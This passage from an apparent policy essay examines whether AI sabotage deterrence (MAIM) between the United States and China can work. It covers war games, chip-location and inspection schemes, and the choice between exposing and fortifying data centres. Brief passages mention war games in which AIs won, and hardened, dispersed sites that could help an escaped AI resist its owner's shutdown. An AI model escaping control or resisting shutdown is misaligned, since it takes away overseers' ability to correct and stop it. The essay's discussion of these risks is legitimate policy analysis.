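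He takes this as a reason to doubt that sabotage can stop a rival from getting superintelligence. The result also gives MAIM's supporters some support, because the sabotage did not escalate out of control as critics expect. The outcome looks much like the equilibrium of Root's opening game, in which both sides do damage and neither gives up.

If sabotage slows both projects by a third, a year of work takes eighteen months. A country that is six months of work behind stays that far behind, but it has more calendar time to negotiate or spy.

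Abecassis does not say how much of each other's progress the players could see. This matters because covert sabotage is easier to keep at a steady level when each side knows roughly what it is sabotaging. A player who had lost track of the other side's project might well have escalated.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which players, usually in four teams, play leading actors in the AI race, including the American and Chinese governments. Its developers report that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". Burdette and Demelash consider this the less likely kind of attack. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because players don't face the consequences of a real war, and attacks that sometimes happen in a game may still be rare in reality.

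The players in that game must have had some idea of who was ahead, because they saw themselves as falling behind. But some of their information was misleading. The technology firms tended to stress safety when they spoke to governments and often gave it a lower priority internally. If a firm's own government can get the wrong impression this way, a foreign government that relies on public statements will do no better. Players also made international agreements, which proved hard to maintain.

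RAND has run a series of exercises for people advising the American government. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one called Two Moonshots, in which participants discuss an AI crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor. Participants looking at the same scenario gave different advice, depending on how fast they thought AI would develop and how much time they thought the United States had. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

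This fits Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on what leaders believe. But the organisers gave the participants the scenario, so the exercise is better evidence of how advisers react to an alarming situation than of whether they would recognise one. In a real crisis, they would also have to argue about whether the intelligence was right.

Two war games run along the lines of AI 2027 ended in opposite ways. In one, a capable and worried American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, the capable and worried government was China's, which considered both an American monopoly and the risk of extinction unacceptable. China closely resembled the state that MAIM assumes will be watching its rival, but the AIs won easily. China had much less leverage than the United States. One game of each kind is weak evidence, particularly because the player in charge of the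 AI drew its goals at random.

### How much a war game can prove

The result of a war game depends largely on its rules. If the facilitator rules that a successful cyberattack delays a project by two months, no number of such attacks will end it, and players will learn that sabotage causes delay because the rules say it does. A different facilitator might rule that losing the three largest data centres ends a project. Neither can check the ruling against past cases. Models have the same weakness, but it is easier to see, since mutual sabotage in the first of Root's games clearly follows from the payoffs.

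Small samples add to the problem. If strikes failed to stop AI development in ten games out of ten, the true chance of stopping it could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, even if the games were independent and perfectly realistic. Games that share rules, facilitators and players are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The players also know that the game is about superintelligence, while real leaders might be preoccupied with an election or a trade dispute during the crucial months. Players are therefore probably quicker than real governments to notice an AI project and to regard it as a mortal threat. In a real race, false alarms may be less likely, and missed warnings more likely, than the exercises suggest.

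Rendall and colleagues think it is very hard to predict how AGI and superintelligence will affect international relations, because both the technology and societies' responses to it are uncertain. War games are still useful for finding moves that nobody had considered and disagreements that advisers did not know they had, but they cannot be used to estimate the probability of war.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) surveys possible futures and is one of the few studies to make visibility an explicit condition. In the future it calls Threat of Sabotage, AI develops slowly because countries threaten each other's projects. This largely requires security that is good enough to keep terrorists and other private groups from getting the models, but poor enough for governments to follow and sabotage each other's work. According to the survey, visibility is likely to be high as long as the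 most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but this could change. The survey describes thinking about this future as "nascent", which is still accurate.

An exercise could test fairly cheaply how visibility affects decisions to attack. Several groups would face the same rival project. Organisers would show some groups its true progress and send the others a mixture of accurate, late and false reports, then count how often each group attacked a harmless project or overlooked a dangerous one. The exercise that CNAS recommends for American officials would be a good place to try this. The results would still come from a game, but they would bear directly on whether deterrence is stable when progress is hidden.

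## Would inspections or better-protected data centres make the balance steadier?

With inspections, a watching state could learn more before deciding whether to attack. If its rival's data centres were better protected, an attack would achieve less, so the watching state would have less reason to attack. But the two measures can conflict, because concealing a data centre to protect it from missiles also keeps inspectors from finding it, and inspections may reveal targets to the watching state.

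### Checking where the chips are

A location check relies on the time signals take to travel. A trusted server sends a random number to a chip. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves that this particular chip has answered, and the server times the exchange:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip seem farther from the server than it is by delaying the answer, but making it seem closer is much harder and would probably require stealing the key.

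Chip makers have got further with this method than with the others. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software and demonstrated it privately, though installation would be optional. The software could help an honest company find stolen chips, but a smuggler would not install it.

China has been suspicious of the idea. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed making such checks compulsory, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia and asked whether its H20 chips contained backdoors. Nvidia said they did not.

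Checks on American chips may also cover a shrinking share of China's hardware. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, while it tried to develop its own. China would have to agree to put location checks in Huawei's chips too.

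### Looking inside the data centres

Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with sales records and read the logs. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips in a large building were not what the owner had declared, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But inspectors can only take samples in buildings they know about.

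A count of chips does not show what they are doing, so an agreement would also need reports of computing use that the other side could trust. Attestation is a cryptographic method that lets a chip prove something about itself or its work. Nvidia's H100 can already sign a statement that it is genuine and running approved basic software. Proving what thousands of chips did during months of training is much harder. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the training and check that each snapshot led to the next.

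*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how an agreement between the United States and China might use such tools. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask to visit a site if the two did not match.

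This would give each side a warning without limiting what the other could build. Daley considers it a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, but still useful.

However, a rule about training runs would miss some of the work that MAIM is supposed to deter. Running 100,000 automated researchers is not a training run, because the models are already trained. A developer might also split a large run into several smaller ones. To catch this work, the rule would have to cover all large uses of computing power, which would mean collecting far more information about ordinary business.

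### What each check would reveal

A watching state needs to know how far its rival has got (*x*), how fast it is moving (*v*) and where its capability becomes decisive (*T*). The checks would help with these to different degrees:

| Check | Rival's position (*x*) | Rival's speed (*v*) | Decisive threshold (*T*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Very little | A little, by limiting hidden hardware | Nothing |
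| Data-centre inspection | Some, if inspectors can see what is running | Some | Nothing |
| Verified reports of computing use | Some, from the size of training runs | More, from the share spent on research | Nothing |
| Tests of unreleased models | The most | Some, if repeated | Very little |

Verified reports of how a rival uses its chips would remove one large source of error. If an analyst knows how many chips the rival has but thinks that anywhere from 10% to 80% of them are doing AI research, the highest estimate of its research computing is eight times the lowest. The reports would not show how efficiently the researchers use their chips, and none of the checks would do much to locate the threshold, which even the developers do not know.

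Even weak inspections could help. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the threat of attack deterred racing once the probability of detection passed about 63%. If spies have a 50% chance of discovering forbidden work and inspectors have an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one of them discovers it is 65%. But if the inspectors visit only the large sites that the spies already watch, they may add almost nothing.

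### The test-ban dispute of 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Early in 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two countries also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

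Daley points out that each number was a government's political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept, not a seismologist's figure. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left underground tests legal, the kind that would have required intrusive inspections.

The difference between three and seven inspections could matter a great deal. Suppose there are 20 suspicious tremors in a year, and four of them are secret tests. Three random inspections have a 51% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have an 85% chance. If there is only one secret test, the chances are 15% and 35%.

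The calculation also shows why it is hard to prove that no secret tests are happening. Suppose a government initially sees a 20% chance that its rival is carrying out four secret tests. If three inspections find nothing, it should lower that estimate to 11%, and after seven clean inspections, to about 4%. In the example of the unsure state, a 10% chance of racing was enough to justify a strike. By that standard, the government would still attack after three clean inspections, but not after seven.

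Inspecting AI laboratories would be harder in one respect than inspecting for underground explosions. An explosion leaves physical evidence, but a laboratory can stop its automated researchers within minutes of hearing that inspectors are coming. Inspectors who reached the right building might then see chips doing ordinary work. They would have to rely on the records, which is why Daley's agreement needs records that are hard to alter.

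### Secrets and targets

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states so rarely agree to arms control. A state has to see enough of its rival's forces to know whether the rival is keeping the agreement, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to reassure one state without exposing the other so much that it would be safer with no agreement.

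Even a state with nothing forbidden to hide may therefore refuse inspections. Suppose that without them it has a 5% chance of suffering a mistaken strike, in which it would lose 10 units, so its expected loss is 0.5. Inspections would remove this risk, but they would also show its rival which buildings and power lines matter most. If there is a 2% chance of a war over Taiwan, and this knowledge would add 30 units to the state's losses in that war, the expected loss from inspections is 0.6, so the state should refuse them.

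This conflict is especially difficult under MAIM, because the threat of sabotage is more effective if the watching state knows what to target. A map of the rival's AI sites would reassure the watching state but also help its hackers attack them.

Inspectors might also learn how to build better AI. They can count warheads without learning how to make them, but a detailed record of a training run might reveal a method that saves their side six months. A decisive capability depends on how far one side is ahead, so the leader could lose much of its advantage by proving that it had kept the agreement.

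In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear work needs distinctive facilities with few other uses, but the military and civilian uses of AI are closely mixed and often identical. Inspectors would therefore have to see both military and commercial secrets to tell them apart.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to control all AI. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" with common standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, including access to profitable markets and higher prices from governments.

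This could make military systems easier to monitor, but it would do less to support MAIM. A company that automated its own research would be doing commercial work on commercial hardware, and its systems could meet every standard for civilian AI until they were good enough to design weapons.

### Can better technology solve the problem?

Attestation is promising because it could in principle prove that a developer had kept to a limit without revealing how it trained its model. Daley warns, however, that progress on one part of the problem can make another worse. Better AI tools would help inspectors find violations in computing records, but they would also help a rival work out secrets from those records, including secrets nobody realised they contained. The owner would then want to release less, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use the added uncertainty to demand more intrusive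 checks.

The two sides would also need a reason to agree to monitoring. Daley thinks monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last. If a lead could become a lasting monopoly, the state that is behind may welcome the warning that monitoring provides, but the leader has little reason to agree to it.

States would therefore find it easiest to agree on inspections when they were least worried about a decisive capability, which is a reason to start early. Several years of records would at least give inspectors a picture of normal activity that they could not put together during a crisis.

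### The case for leaving data centres exposed

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, recommends that states hold back from fortifying their AI projects, because a threat of sabotage deters only if the sabotage would work. If a state's data centres were impossible to disable, rivals would have to give in or attack something else, such as the state's leaders or armed forces.

Exposure could also make a watching state more patient, since it would not have to hurry to strike before its rival finished digging.

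This argument assumes that an AI project could yield a decisive capability and the watching state will find out in time to stop it. It is therefore strongest if takeoff lasts months or years and the watching state can see the forbidden work. If visibility is poor, exposed data centres are easy targets for governments reacting to a false alarm.

### The case for protecting them

Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which would replace the threat of sabotage with four policies. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and make both its AI industry and the rest of society harder to disrupt. For the industry, this means concealing, dispersing and hardening sites, actively defending them, and keeping spare capacity.

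Mazarr does not expect a promise to be enough by itself, because the two countries trust each other too little. Mazarr relies mainly on the protection, and wants an equivalent of the secure nuclear forces of the Cold War, so that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation.

However, a defender can retaliate only if it knows who attacked. Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues notes that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations may remain covert, which weakens a threat to punish them. Defences that make an attack likely to fail work even when the attacker is unknown. Mueller also considers rewarding a rival for restraint, for example by sharing technology, which would make it less desperate to stop the project.

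Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, which also relies on resilience and on ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many long-term options as possible. They do not intend the strategy to win the race or slow it down.

Resilience makes the most sense if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. A country that missed some of its rival's progress would then have time to respond, so it would need to see much less of that progress than MAIM requires. A fast takeoff would severely test either plan. Protecting data centres at home would not stop a rival that suddenly gained a decisive capability, and the country would need to have the means to counter its rival's new weapons ready beforehand.

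Protecting data centres could also help an AI that had escaped its owner's control. Copies of the model at many hardened sites would be harder for foreigners to destroy and might be harder for the owner to shut down. Leaving data centres exposed avoids this problem, which is an advantage for MAIM if loss of control is the main danger.

### Partial protection may be the most dangerous

In the earlier detection example, a strike cost the watching state 10 and an unstopped race cost it 100. If a strike may fail,

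standard of proof = cost of a strike / (chance that it works × cost of an unstopped race)

The table shows this standard beside the detection probability needed to deter racing:

| Chance that a strike works | Detection needed to deter racing | Standard of proof for a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 10% |
| 75% | 76% | 13% |
| 50% | 95% | 20% |
| 40% | Impossible | 25% |
| 10% | Impossible | 100% |

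Protecting data centres makes a government demand better evidence before it attacks, which should reduce mistaken strikes. It also makes the threat of attack a weaker deterrent. Each side of the argument emphasises one of these effects.

The worst range is between a 10% and a 45% chance that a strike works, because the two states would get both a race and an attack. The developing state should race if the chance is below 45%, even if it is sure of being caught. The watching state should still strike a rival that it knows is racing as long as the chance is above 10%, because a 10% chance of avoiding a loss of 100 is worth 10.

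Protecting the existing data centres might take as long as building them did, so a state could spend a long time in this dangerous range before it was safe. Frelinger and Mueller recommend ways of countering a rival's forces that would shorten that time. If these measures reduced the loss from an unstopped race to 30, the watching state would stop attacking once a strike had less than a 33% chance of working. They would also make racing less rewarding, because dominance would be harder to achieve.

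### Would protection look like a bid for dominance?

A government that buries its data centres might be preparing to race ahead in AI, or it might be afraid of being bombed. Since Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres, every large operator has had an ordinary reason to worry about attack. Stronger computer security is even less suspicious, because companies need it to keep out thieves.

Timing would matter more than the measures themselves. If both countries protected their data centres gradually, and long before either seemed close to a decisive capability, neither would learn much from this about the other's intentions. If one suddenly moved its best chips underground while its laboratories were reporting rapid progress, the other would have good reason for alarm.

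Hendrycks and Khoja treat protection as a sign of hostile intent mainly when a state also refuses to be transparent and carries on after milder attacks. A state could avoid most of that suspicion by protecting its sites without hiding them. The superpowers did something like this with their missiles. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, signed in 1972, banned deliberate concealment that would stop the other side from counting missile launchers, but let both sides keep their launchers in hardened silos.

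The same distinction could reduce the conflict between inspection and protection. In the example of the innocent state, inspections would have added 30 to its losses in a war by revealing its targets. If better protection cut this added loss to 10, the expected loss from inspections would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. That is less than the 0.5 the state expects to lose from a mistaken strike, so it should let the inspectors in.

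Hardening could make a state more willing to be inspected, though it would not protect the state's training methods. The parts of Mazarr's plan that involve concealment are harder to reconcile with inspection. Supporters of MAIM would still object that a visible project nobody can stop is not much better than a hidden one.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the latest round of talks, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration.

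After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, they told their representatives to set up a new channel for talks, according to CNAS. In September, when Xi visited the White House, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and create a communication channel for serious incidents. Bessent had described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency".

The governments describe their agreement in slightly different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement about "Super Intelligence", which is Trump's name for AI in general, and a Chinese statement about "AI". More seriously, neither statement defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear what would be serious enough to raise through the channel or what each side would tell the other.

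They had not settled this publicly two months later. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reports that Bessent, in remarks released on 11 November, gave no starting date but said the governments planned to compare their methods of testing advanced models before release. A follow-up, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, adds that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

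Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's official account of the AI talks was a single line about better communication, security risks and human control (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Trump also warned at the summit that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

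Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because a human and a computer can send the same order to the same missile. Even if it could be checked, a limit on autonomous weapons would not restrict AI research.

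### Can either side now verify the other's progress?

None of these agreements lets the United States or China verify the other's progress. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, says that the dialogue and the incident channel have no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. Lonergan compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and accidents less likely to escalate.

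If an American AI system broke into a Chinese network by accident, China might think a sabotage campaign had begun. A prompt warning from the American government could prevent that mistake, particularly if it arrived before China found the intrusion. But each government would decide what to report. A government close to a decisive capability would not have to mention it, and its rival could not conclude anything from its silence.

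The planned exchange on testing comes closest to addressing how to measure progress. If both countries used the same tests, their scores would at least be comparable. Each could still withhold its best model or report a false result, so the scores would be evidence only if the other side could check how the tests were run.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials also expect the talks to give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason for Washington to talk, but it also gives Beijing good reason to say little, as Coe and Vaynman's argument would predict.

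Chinese companies have recently begun to disclose more voluntarily. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, of which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes tests by outsiders, and DeepSeek has commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. Such reports help a foreign government understand products already on sale, but they reveal little about unreleased models, where a decisive capability would probably appear first.

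Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could extend the incident channel to include advance notice of very large training runs, as Daley proposes, without agreeing to any limit on AI. Each side would have to trust the other's notices until there were records it could check.
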